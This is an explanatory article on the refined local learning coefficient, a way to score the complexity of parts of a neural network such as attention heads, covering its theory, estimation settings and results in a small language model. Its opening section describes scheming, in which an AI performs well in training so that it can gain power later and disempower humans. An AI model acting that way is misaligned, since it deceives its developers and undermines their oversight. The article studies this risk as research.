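# Measuring the complexity of parts of a neural network without assuming the network is modular

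## Why someone would want the complexity of one part of a network

A complexity measure is a number that measures how complicated a trained neural network's solution is. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network predicts its training data. Training usually uses gradient descent, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses a small random batch of the data.

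Most complexity measures apply to a whole network. A few apply to a component, meaning any chosen set of the weights, and do not require first showing that the component works independently of the rest. One reason to want such a measure comes from AI safety, where researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

### The simplicity argument for scheming

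Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer as an AI system that understands how its developers are training it and performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the related term "deceptive alignment" for a system that pursues a long-term goal it knows differs from the intended one, and disempowers humans to achieve it. It rates this outcome as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the deployment context and the model's inductive biases. Many solutions can fit the training data, and inductive biases are the tendencies that determine which one a network learns.

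The simplicity argument starts from the possibility that one of these biases may be a preference for simple solutions. Suppose that several kinds of network would earn the same high score in training, some because they have the intended goal and others because they are scheming. Many different goals could motivate scheming, since power is useful for most long-term ends, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. With so many goals that could motivate scheming, the simplest of them is probably simpler than the intended goal, so training that favours simplicity may favour schemers.

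*You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises a broader version of the worry. Human values may require a network to represent many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions, so a bias towards simplicity could lead training to a cruder substitute even when the data make the aligned behaviour uniquely optimal.

These arguments depend on what "simple" means. Carlsmith distinguishes several senses in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the same report. One, which he finds in the work of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is the length of the program needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. That length depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith more often uses what he calls parameter simplicity, which is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm, with fewer meaning simpler. This version needs no translation into another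 language, and it concerns a resource that is scarce during training. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for other work, which could raise the network's reward. He also warns against using "simpler" to mean just "more probable beforehand", because the claim that training favours simple solutions would then be true by definition. He leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity.

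The quantity at issue in the argument is the complexity of a goal, which is only one part of what a network has learned. Carlsmith describes a toy analysis by Hubinger that makes this explicit:

complexity of the algorithm ≈ complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimization procedure + complexity of the goal

Hubinger assumes that schemers and non-schemers have the same world model (knowledge of how things are) and the same optimization procedure (method for finding actions that serve a goal). The complexities of those two parts therefore cancel in the comparison, leaving only the complexity of the goal. A complexity score for the entire network would also include everything else the network knows, which would make the goal's contribution hard to detect, especially if Carlsmith is right that the differences between goals may be quite small.

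### Why shared weights make this hard

In some software, the goal term would be easy to measure. For example, a route planner might store its map in one file, its search routine in another and the destination in a third. Its programmer can replace the destination without changing the map, and can measure the destination's complexity by the length of the third file. The planner is modular, meaning that it divides into parts that someone can describe and change independently.

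Training does not guarantee that a neural network stores its goal separately from its knowledge. Carlsmith points out that a schemer and a non-schemer would both need concepts such as honesty and reward in their world models, because both have to understand what their training rewards. The relevant complexity of a goal is therefore the extra complexity needed to pursue something the network already has a concept of. He finds it plausible that SGD could repurpose the parameters that represent the concept so that they also steer behaviour. There would then be no obvious way to decide how much of their complexity belongs to the goal. Counting all of the shared parameters would include knowledge the network needed anyway, while counting none would imply that the goal adds no complexity.

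Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, gives further reason to expect sharing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts (polysemanticity), and notes that many behaviours depend on distributed representations and multiple redundant pathways. Researchers have found that they can make some language models more or less likely to refuse a request by changing their internal activity along a single direction. The survey points out that these models may also represent refusal elsewhere, and that the direction may not fully explain it.

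Three terms from this research recur in work on the complexity of components.

An attention head is a small unit of a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. The head computes a "query" vector at one position, compares it with "key" vectors at others, and turns the comparisons into proportions. It then mixes "value" vectors from those positions in these proportions and adds the result to the stream. Four weight matrices, one each for the queries, keys, values and output, determine this computation. They contain 4dh weights, where d is the number of numbers in the stream at each position and h is the number the head works with internally. The head is a convenient component to study because its weights can be listed from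 the architecture alone. Being able to list them doesn't show that the network is modular, since a head in a later layer computes with whatever earlier heads have added to the stream.

Ablation tests how important a component is by removing its output, or replacing it with something uninformative, and measuring how much the network's predictions change. The size of that change doesn't measure the component's complexity, because an attention head that follows one crude rule could greatly affect the predictions, and a head with an intricate function could matter only for rare inputs.

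A circuit is a set of components that carry out a particular computation together, as shown by interventions such as ablation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, it helps the network predict C, which neither of its two attention heads could do alone. The first head, in an early layer, copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the first B. The second head, in a later layer, uses that information to find C when the network processes the second B.

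Circuits seldom have clear boundaries, even though they might seem the natural parts of a network to score. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when corrupted activity replaces the activity everywhere outside it. They report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A measure that worked only on self-contained parts would therefore rarely apply.

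### The local learning coefficient

The measures that avoid this requirement build on the local learning coefficient (LLC), a score for whole networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LLC, adapting a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

Let w* be the weights at the end of training, and suppose that no nearby setting has a lower loss. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the nearby settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. These settings fill some volume V(ε) in the space of possible weights. As the tolerance tightens, the volume shrinks, and for small ε it follows a power law:

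V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the LLC. In some cases the law has an additional factor, a power of log(1/ε), which changes the volume much more slowly than ε^λ does.

Networks with a single weight w, free to vary between −1 and 1, show how the exponent behaves.

If the loss is w², the settings within tolerance run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2·ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. If the network does not use the weight, the loss is the same everywhere, and the whole interval from −1 to 1 is within any tolerance. Its length, 2, does not depend on ε, so the exponent of ε is 0 and the LLC is 0.

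| Loss | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| constant (unused weight) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

Lau and colleagues interpret the exponent λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved. This is half a bit for the loss w², a quarter of a bit for w⁴, and zero for the unused weight. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision.

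With more weights, the easiest case is a loss that is a sum of squares. The LLC is then half the number of squares, as Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, explains in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a network has ten weights and each appears in the loss as a separate square, the LLC is 5. If only eight appear, the other two can vary without changing the loss, and the LLC is 4.

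This freedom to change the weights in some directions without changing the loss is called degeneracy, and it is common in neural networks. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros. The zeros cancel whatever reaches that column, so the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can take any values. Degenerate directions can also meet. If two weights a and b have a loss of a²b², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The area within tolerance is of order ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), and the exponent gives an LLC of 1/2. By comparison, a loss of a² + b² has an LLC of 1.

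An older tool for finding such directions is the Fisher information matrix, or Fisher matrix. It describes, to second order, how fast a network's predictions change as its weights move in each direction. Where the predictions match the true distribution, it equals the matrix of second derivatives of the gap between the two. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive in every direction. The LLC of a regular model with d weights is always d/2, so knowing it adds nothing to knowing the number of weights. Neural networks are singular, meaning not regular, and their LLC can be far below d/2.

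The one-weight examples also show that the Fisher matrix can fail to distinguish a weight that matters a little from one that does not matter at all. If the loss in each example measures the gap in predictions, the matrix is a single number, which is 2 for w² and 0 for both w⁴ and the unused weight. The LLC is 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for the unused weight.

### Why a low score counts as simple

The LLC has a stronger claim to measure simplicity than the geometric picture alone would give it, because it appears in a formula for how a Bayesian learner distributes its belief. Such a learner never settles on one set of weights. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings, and after n examples it reweights every setting by the probability that the setting gave to those examples. The result is the posterior. The free energy F of a region of settings is minus the logarithm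 of the region's total weight after this step, before the learner rescales all the weights to sum to one. A region with lower free energy has a larger share of the posterior. For a region around a solution w*, Watanabe's theory gives

F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ · log n

where L(w*) is the average loss per example and log is the natural logarithm.

The first term is the solution's total error on the data. A rough calculation shows where the second comes from. If a nearby setting has a loss ε higher than that of w*, its posterior weight after n examples is lower by a factor of e^(−nε), so only settings with ε up to about 1/n still contribute much. By the volume law, these settings occupy a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n plus a constant. The second term therefore penalizes solutions that work only when their weights lie within narrow limits. Such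 a solution starts with little of the prior near it and loses a larger share of that as the data accumulate.

When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior therefore gives more probability to the one with the lower LLC. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls this internal model selection. The effect grows with the amount of data. After a million examples, a difference of 1/2 in the LLC gives odds of a thousand to one, to leading order.

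When the losses differ, the posterior depends on both accuracy and simplicity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.001 per example but an LLC higher by 5. After 1,000 examples, its lower loss contributes 1 in its favor and its higher LLC contributes about 35 against it, so the simpler solution has most of the posterior. After 100,000 examples, the figures are 100 and about 58, so the complex solution has most of it. The change comes at around 55,000 examples.

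The same coefficient governs how well the Bayesian learner predicts new data. If some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, the expected prediction error is about λ/n. Levine writes that simplicity in this theory means a smaller learning coefficient, "not fewer parameters". The LLC is therefore a candidate for the measure Carlsmith left unspecified. It resembles a count of the parameters in use, except that a weight adds 1/2 if the loss constrains it quadratically, less if the constraint is looser, and nothing if the weight has no effect on the loss. The argument about schemers may require a different kind of simplicity.

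### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train networks with gradient descent, but the free energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet write that the correspondence between the two "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Lau and colleagues likewise suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that the LLC also plays a role in the biases of SGD. The simplicity argument is about what actual training runs produce, so it can use the LLC as its measure only if there is some such link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

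Some theoretical work supports a partial connection. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, under reasonable settings, its local steady state is effectively a tempered (flattened or sharpened) version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which regions the process can reach. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees growing empirical evidence that methods like SGD prefer degenerate solutions, though little reason to expect this in advance, and proposes a mechanism. Larsson studies an idealised form of gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, moving among parameter settings that all have zero loss. The calculations suggest that the process drifts towards settings with a lower LLC and that the pull becomes extremely strong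 close to them. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to this limiting behaviour. The result also requires a smooth (analytic) loss, which excludes some common networks, and the method does not immediately extend to less uniform noise.

Experiments on the question have to estimate the LLC, because nobody can compute the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues make small random changes to the trained weights, under a rule that keeps them close to w* and favours low loss, and estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises on average. Their estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, a simplified type of network whose true LLC is known from theory. Estimates for ordinary image or language models can't be checked this way, so comparisons between related models are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

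In experiments using this estimator on ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step into the next) all led to lower LLCs and better accuracy on test images, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. This is consistent with a bias toward simple solutions that depends on how the network is trained, but it does not establish that the lower LLCs caused the better accuracy.

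Wang and Murfet came closer to a direct test. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but the training data also fitted a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They left strings that only the counting rule accepts out of training and used them afterwards to test which rule each model had learned. The 100 models trained on the original data had a mean accuracy of 0.310 on these strings, and most followed the counting rule. They then added training examples chosen to raise the LLC of the nesting solution, and confirmed that the LLC of the counting solution hardly changed. All 100 models trained on the new data learned the counting rule, and mean accuracy fell to 0.004.

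An attempt to push models the other way also worked, raising the mean to 0.497. The added examples were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and the nesting solution's fell further. In both experiments, the models moved towards the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's, as the Bayesian account predicts. However, the task is tiny, and added examples may affect training in ways other than through the LLC.

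Even with a firm link to gradient descent, the LLC of a whole network would not give the simplicity argument the number it needs, because it measures the complexity of the world model, the goal and everything else together. Murfet told Filan that a first step towards separating them is to freeze every weight except those of one attention head, then compute the LLC as if the head were a whole model.

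## Scoring a chosen set of weights with the rest held fixed

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) turned this suggestion into a definition and an estimation procedure in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their refined LLC scores any chosen set of weights on any chosen data. They applied it mainly to the attention heads of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights.

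### The definition

Divide the network's weights into the component, V, and all the others, U. After training, the weights in U have the values u* and those in V have the values v*. Keep U at u* and let only V vary. For a small tolerance t, let vol(t) be the volume of the settings v near v* for which the loss ℓ(u*, v) is within t of the trained loss ℓ(u*, v*). The refined LLC of V is

λ(V) = −lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ] as t → 0

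This is the same exponent as before, measured in fewer dimensions. If vol(t) is proportional to t^λ, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), and the formula returns λ.

Like the whole-network LLC, the score is the number of extra bits needed each time the tolerance is halved. It is a rate, not the total length of a description. A head that scores 20 would need another 200 bits for ten halvings, in addition to the bits needed to reach the starting tolerance.

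The score cannot exceed half the number of weights in V. In the model Wang and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 256 numbers at each position and each layer has eight heads. If each head works with 32 numbers internally, it has 4 × 256 × 32 = 32,768 weights, so its score is at most 16,384.

Although only V varies, ℓ is still the loss of the whole network. Changing a head's weights alters what the head adds to the residual stream, which later parts of the network use, and the change counts only to the extent that it makes the final predictions worse. The definition therefore works even for a head that depends heavily on other heads, but the score describes the component only as it operates alongside these particular frozen weights.

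In a network with two weights, a and b, and a loss of a²b², the score of a depends on the value at which b is frozen. If b is frozen at 2, the loss is 4a², and a has a score of 1/2 at its trained value of 0. If b is frozen at 0, the loss is zero whatever a is, and a has a score of 0. Because each score depends on the frozen weights, the scores of the parts need not add up to the score of the whole.

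The score also depends on what counts as holding the rest fixed. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC of a whole network stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. For a component, this is guaranteed only for changes of coordinates within V. For example, suppose a network has weights a and b, both trained to 0, and a loss of a². The weight b doesn't affect the loss, so its score is 0. If we instead describe the same network by b and the difference d = a − b, the loss becomes (d + b)². With d frozen at 0, the score of b is now 1/2, because changing b while holding d fixed also changes a. The architecture gives an attention head a natural set of coordinates, but a component chosen in another way may not have one.

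### Changing the data

The loss in the definition need not be the loss on the training data. Wang and colleagues allow any data distribution in its place, which gives three versions of the score:

- The weight-refined LLC restricts the weights to V and keeps the training distribution.
- The data-refined LLC lets all the weights vary but computes the loss on another distribution.
- The weight- and data-refined LLC does both.

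With no restriction and no change of data, the result is the ordinary LLC.

Wang and colleagues interpret a head's weight-refined LLC as the information the head contains about all the patterns in the training data. Computing the loss on code instead is meant to measure only the information about patterns that occur in code. They therefore expected an induction head, which continues repeated text, to score higher on code than on the training data, because code often repeats variable names and syntax.

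Another model can also supply the predictions that the loss treats as correct. In one measurement, Wang and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions and those of a one-layer transformer. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This measurement is meant to show how much information a component holds about the simple patterns that a one-layer model can predict.

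### How the estimate works

The procedure adapts the estimator that Lau and colleagues built for whole networks. It draws random settings of V from a distribution in which the probability of a setting v is proportional to

exp( −nβ · ℓ(u*, v) − (γ/2) · |v − v*|² )

The first term makes settings with a high loss less probable. Here n is the number of data examples and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1, this term weights the data as an ordinary Bayesian posterior does, and smaller values weaken, or temper, its effect. The second term makes settings far from v* less probable, and the localization strength γ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance.

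The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at v* and repeatedly applies the update

v ← v + (ε/2) · [ −nβ · ∇ℓ(u*, v) + γ · (v* − v) ] + noise

where ε is the step size and ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss with respect to v, computed on a small batch of data. One part of the update pushes the weights towards lower loss, another pulls them back towards v*, and the noise, which has variance ε for each weight, keeps them moving. Wang and colleagues project each update onto V, which means that they apply the part that changes V and drop the part that would change U. If they are using a different data distribution, both the slopes and the recorded losses come from it.

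The estimate is the average rise in loss over the draws, multiplied by nβ:

estimated λ(V) = nβ · [ average of ℓ(u*, v) over the draws − ℓ(u*, v*) ]

The factor of nβ comes from the volume law. If the volume of weight settings whose loss is within e of the trained loss is proportional to e^λ, then the volume of settings whose gap is close to e is proportional to e^(λ−1). Ignoring localization, the sampler weights these settings by exp(−nβe). The average gap is then λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ.

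Wang and colleagues compare this score to an ablation of a component's weights instead of its output, because it measures the expected change in loss under typical small disturbances to those weights.

### The published settings

For their language model, Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, an nβ of 30 and a localization strength of 200. They ran four independent chains of 200 draws each and kept every draw, including those from the initial "burn-in" period in which the sampler settles down.

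These choices are far from those in the underlying theory. Lau and colleagues derive an estimator with β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 8,700 for 100,000 examples. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers have found other temperatures more convenient because the sampler behaves better, and that Watanabe's theorem still applies if β is a constant multiple of 1/log n. But the theorem concerns the limit as n grows. If nβ stays at 30 in that limit, β is not a constant multiple of 1/log n, and adding data need not bring the estimate closer to the true score.

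Other studies use quite different settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which estimates the LLC of whole networks, also sets nβ to 30, but uses a localization strength of 0.01 and a step size of 0.00005. It runs eight chains for 4,000 steps and discards the first 2,500 steps of each as burn-in.

The theory also has gaps, whatever settings the sampler uses. The definition considers only weights inside a small ball around the trained weights, whereas the sampler uses a softer pull toward them, with strength γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two versions give the same exponent under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) adds that computing slopes on small batches saves a lot of computation but loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

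### What finite settings do to the score

A quadratic loss shows how much the settings matter, because its true score is known. Suppose the loss rises by ½μv² along some direction, where μ is the curvature. The sampling distribution along that direction is then a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average rise in loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

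½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives this formula for any number of directions, whose contributions are added together. The true contribution of each direction with positive curvature μ is 1/2, but with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimated contribution is half of 30μ/(30μ + 200).

The table shows what an ideal sampler would return for a component with three directions, whose curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01. It covers the two localization strengths above, with nβ at 30 in both cases.

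| Curvature | True contribution | Estimate, γ = 200 | Estimate, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.53 | 1.48 |

With the stronger localization, the estimate is about a third of the true score. The pull towards v* keeps the sampler so close that the two shallower directions add little to the estimate. A direction contributes half its true value when nβμ equals γ, which at these settings means a curvature of about 6.7. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions steeper than this, though each direction's contribution rises gradually with its curvature.

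Weak localization is an improvement only if the sampler runs for long enough. With a step size of 0.00005 and a γ of 0.01, the direction with curvature 0.01 would take more than 100,000 steps to settle, so a chain of 4,000 steps would miss most of that direction's contribution.

The step size also introduces an error. Lau and colleagues call it the most important setting because steps that are too small can leave the sampler short of equilibrium and make the estimate too low, while steps that are too large make the estimate too high or make the calculation diverge. Ji and colleagues derive a formula for the estimate, assuming a quadratic loss and exact slopes. With the published step size of 0.001, their formula gives a contribution of about 2.3 instead of 0.47 for the direction with curvature 100. The total for the three directions is then about 2.4, well above the true score of 1.5, whereas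 an ideal sampler's total would be well below it. Above a curvature of about 127, each update overshoots by more than the last and the sampler becomes unstable.

Real losses are not quadratic far from the trained weights, and their shape can stop such a runaway, but the limit may still matter in practice. Wang and colleagues report that the largest curvature in their whole network reached about 5,000 at some point in training, although directions with that much curvature need not lie within a single head. In a much larger model, Ji and colleagues found that standard samplers moved weights by several times their own size.

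Lau and colleagues recommend tuning the step size so that a related sampler would accept an average of 90–95% of the proposed steps. They also recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding the samples before that point. More recent work, such as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), keeps the same formula for the estimate but samples with a preconditioned version of SGLD, which adapts the step size as it runs.

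### Estimates can change when the true score does not

The curvature along a direction depends on the units of the weights. Rewriting a weight in units ten times as large changes a curvature of 1 to 100. The true contribution is still 1/2, but an ideal sampler with the published nβ and γ would give an estimate of 0.47 instead of 0.07. The estimate can also differ between two attention heads that compute the same function. Multiplying a head's value matrix by ten and dividing its output matrix by ten leaves its behaviour unchanged, but makes the loss shallower along the value weights and steeper along the output weights.

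Changing the data can have the same effect. Suppose code makes up 1% of the training data, and a weight affects predictions only on code, where the loss has a curvature of 100. The curvature on the full training data is then 1. Using only code instead of the full training data raises the estimate from 0.07 to 0.47, although the true score is 1/2 in both cases.

Ji and colleagues prove a more general version of this point for a loss that measures how far predictions are from the trained network's. If two data distributions give every input probabilities within a fixed factor of each other, the true LLC is the same on both, although the estimates can differ. A data-refined estimate may therefore rise because the component matters more often on the new data, even though the exponent that defines its complexity has not changed. Such a rise can still help show what the component is for, but it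 is weaker evidence about how complex the component is.

### Negative scores

The definition requires v* to be a local minimum, meaning no nearby setting of V has a lower loss. If v* is not a local minimum, the sampler can move from its starting point to a lower loss, and the estimate can be negative.

The estimated score can be negative when the sampler starts away from a minimum. For example, a single weight u with loss ½(u − 1)² has its minimum at u = 1, but the sampler might start at u = 0, where the loss is 0.5. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the draws have an average position of 0.13 and an average loss of about 0.38. Subtracting the starting loss gives −0.12, and multiplying by nβ gives a score of about −3.6. The true score at the minimum is 1/2, and a true LLC is never negative.

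A researcher can tell that something is wrong when a score is negative, but may not notice a smaller error that leaves the score positive. If the minimum is at 0.1 instead of 1, the estimate is 0.03, whereas an ideal sampler starting at the minimum would give 0.07. The slope has reduced the estimate by more than half.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates from real experiments, which arose when the sampler moved from the solution under study to a different one with a lower loss. Reducing the step size helped, but the sampler then needed more steps. Lau and colleagues also suggest shorter chains or stronger localization, but warn that shorter chains may explore too little and stronger localization may outweigh the loss. They advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 in such cases. The example above shows the trade-off. Setting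 γ to 0.01 gave nearly the right total when the sampler started at a minimum, but here it changes the score from −3.6 to −14.5.

The problem is especially relevant to data refinement. At a minimum of the average loss on the training data, no small change to the network can reduce that loss, including a change to V alone with U frozen. But the same weights may not be at a minimum of the loss on different data. A head that balances code against ordinary prose could probably predict code better if its weights moved a little, though it would then predict prose worse. In that case, its trained weights are not at a minimum of the loss on code alone, so the definition does not strictly apply. If two heads have different scores on code, the one with the lower score might be simpler, or it might have more room to improve on code.

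Sometimes the new loss has the same minima as the old one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the estimator to systems trained by reward, and uses one fixed loss to compare models trained under different settings. This comparison makes sense because the best solutions are the same at every setting.

Ji and colleagues use a more general remedy, which is to define the loss as the KL divergence from the trained network's own predictions instead of by how well the network predicts the data. This loss is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so the trained weights are an exact minimum on any inputs. The change slightly alters what the score measures, which is now how precisely the component's weights must be set to preserve the network's current behavior on those inputs, whether or not its predictions are correct.

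### Whether the order of the scores is reliable

Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They write that there is no clear way to tell whether a network is at a local minimum, and that it is unlikely to be at one during training, when they take most of their measurements. They also say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate in transformers, where the true LLC is unknown. But they say they have reason to believe the order is correct, so that if one head has a higher estimate than another, its true score is higher too.

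The claim does not hold in general, though it is plausible for components whose losses have similar shapes, since the settings would then distort their scores in similar ways. A component with three directions of curvature 100 has a true score of 1.5, while one with ten directions of curvature 1 has a true score of 5. With the published nβ and γ, even an ideal sampler would give them scores of 1.41 and 0.65, which reverses their order.

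The best evidence for the estimator's accuracy comes from tests on the deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues, but those tests used very different settings from the ones used for the attention heads. The localization strength was 1, and nβ was between about 8,700 and 72,000. The chains ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, of which only the last tenth counted. At these settings, a direction contributes half its true value when its curvature is about 0.0001, whereas at the settings used for the attention heads, the curvature must be 6.7. The success of those tests is therefore weak evidence that the heads' scores are in the right order.

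When Wang and colleagues compared whole-network scores on several data sets with earlier results, the boundaries between stages of training had shifted slightly. They thought this was more likely due to a change in one of the settings, nβ, from 23 to 30 than to the change of data. The overall pattern of stages remained, so comparing the shapes of curves measured at the same settings is better supported than drawing conclusions from a small difference between two scores.

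## What the score showed for attention heads in a small language model

Wang and colleagues computed the refined LLC of all 16 attention heads in their two-layer language model at many points during training, then compared the scores with what the heads do. The model has no MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that most transformers have between attention layers. It has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Training took about 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

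They divide this training into five stages. The model first learns which token tends to follow which, then longer common phrases. In the third stage, from about step 6,500 to 8,500, it develops previous-token heads. In the fourth, it forms induction heads, which complete the induction circuit, and in the fifth it converges.

### What each head does

Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from 0, so head 1:5 is the sixth head of the second layer. To find out what a head does without using its score, they replaced its output with the average output and found the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 samples of text, whose predictions worsened most. They sorted these tokens by pattern with a program and inspected the results by hand. They also checked which positions each head attends to. The examples below treat each word as one token.

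| Type | Heads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | At "Street" in "Harlow Street", the head attends to "Harlow" |
| Current-token | 0:5 | At "Street", the head attends to "Street" itself |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | If "Harlow Street" came earlier, the head predicts "Street" when "Harlow" appears again |
| Multigram | the other 11 | The head predicts "Press" after "Associated", or "from" a few words after "prevent" |

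A multigram is a group of tokens that often occur in the same order, with or without other tokens between them. The multigram category includes every head that doesn't fit another description. Head 1:5 mostly closes brackets and quotation marks, which account for 98% of its worst-affected tokens. Head 1:3 often completes split constructions such as "neither … nor". Wang and colleagues class both as bracket-matching heads within the multigram group. The researchers do not fully understand the current-token head.

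Later work has kept this division. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the same model and lists the same previous-token, current-token and induction heads. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses a related method, which measures how components respond to small shifts in the data, to identify head roles and the induction circuit in the same kind of model.

### Heads of the same type develop alike

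The heads' score curves start out similar and then separate. Heads of the same type tend to have curves of similar height and shape. Most final scores are between about 20 and 50, far below the theoretical maximum of 16,384.

Wang and colleagues tested this visual impression with four clustering algorithms, which sort curves into groups by similarity and had no information about the head types. They represented each head by its score curve on the training data joined to its score curve on computer code. With two groups in layer 1, three algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, while the fourth grouped the induction heads with the two bracket-matching heads. With two groups in layer 0, all four separated the previous-token and current-token heads from the five multigram heads. With three groups in layer 0, two algorithms recovered the three head types exactly,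 while the other two split the multigram heads instead.

The agreement is good, but it involves very few heads. Two heads chosen at random from eight would be the induction heads one time in 28. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of groups by looking at the curves, and they say that standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer.

Wang and colleagues write that they could not have clustered the heads by score without seeing how the scores changed during training. Heads that do quite different things can have similar final scores, so someone without saved copies of the network from earlier in training would learn much less from the scores about what each head does.

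### Heads that store more have higher scores

In layer 1, heads that follow a simple rule tend to end with lower scores than heads that memorize many phrases. An induction head can continue any repeated sequence with one copying rule. A head that predicts "Press" after "Associated" and "from" after "prevent" has to store each phrase separately, which plausibly requires more of its weights to have particular values.

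Wang and colleagues also counted the different multigrams associated with each head. Among the multigram heads, this count correlates with the final score, with an r² of 0.78 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 1, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. Layer 0 has only five such heads and layer 1 has six, so a single unusual head could change these figures considerably. The count is also rough because it covers only the patterns among a head's 1,000 worst-affected tokens and includes phrases with gaps only if they were on a list prepared in advance.

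This experiment comes closer than any other to showing that the score measures complexity in the everyday sense. Here the score tracks how much a head has stored. The model has no two heads that store equally little but where one follows a short procedure and the other a long, intricate one, so the result doesn't show whether the score would distinguish them.

### Two induction heads that differ on code

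At the end of training, the two induction heads have almost identical scores on the training data. On code from GitHub, head 1:6 scores significantly higher than head 1:7. As Wang and colleagues had predicted, the induction heads score higher on code than on the training data, and the layer 1 multigram heads score lower.

The gap suggested that head 1:6 specializes in the kinds of repetition found in code, and ablation supported this. Removing 1:6 mostly harms predictions involving punctuation and special characters, while the predictions that depend on 1:7 occur in text that looks more like ordinary prose.

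The scores on code also suggested that the two heads form at different times, since the curve for 1:6 peaks several thousand steps after the curve for 1:7. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured how much the model benefits from having more preceding text, by comparing its average loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th. When they ablated 1:7, this benefit appeared around when the code score for 1:6 peaked. When they ablated 1:6, it appeared around when the code score for 1:7 peaked.

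These checks are good evidence that the two heads have different jobs, but weaker evidence that head 1:6 is the more complex one on code. An estimate can rise just because a component matters more often on the new data.

### How the scores led to the multigram circuit

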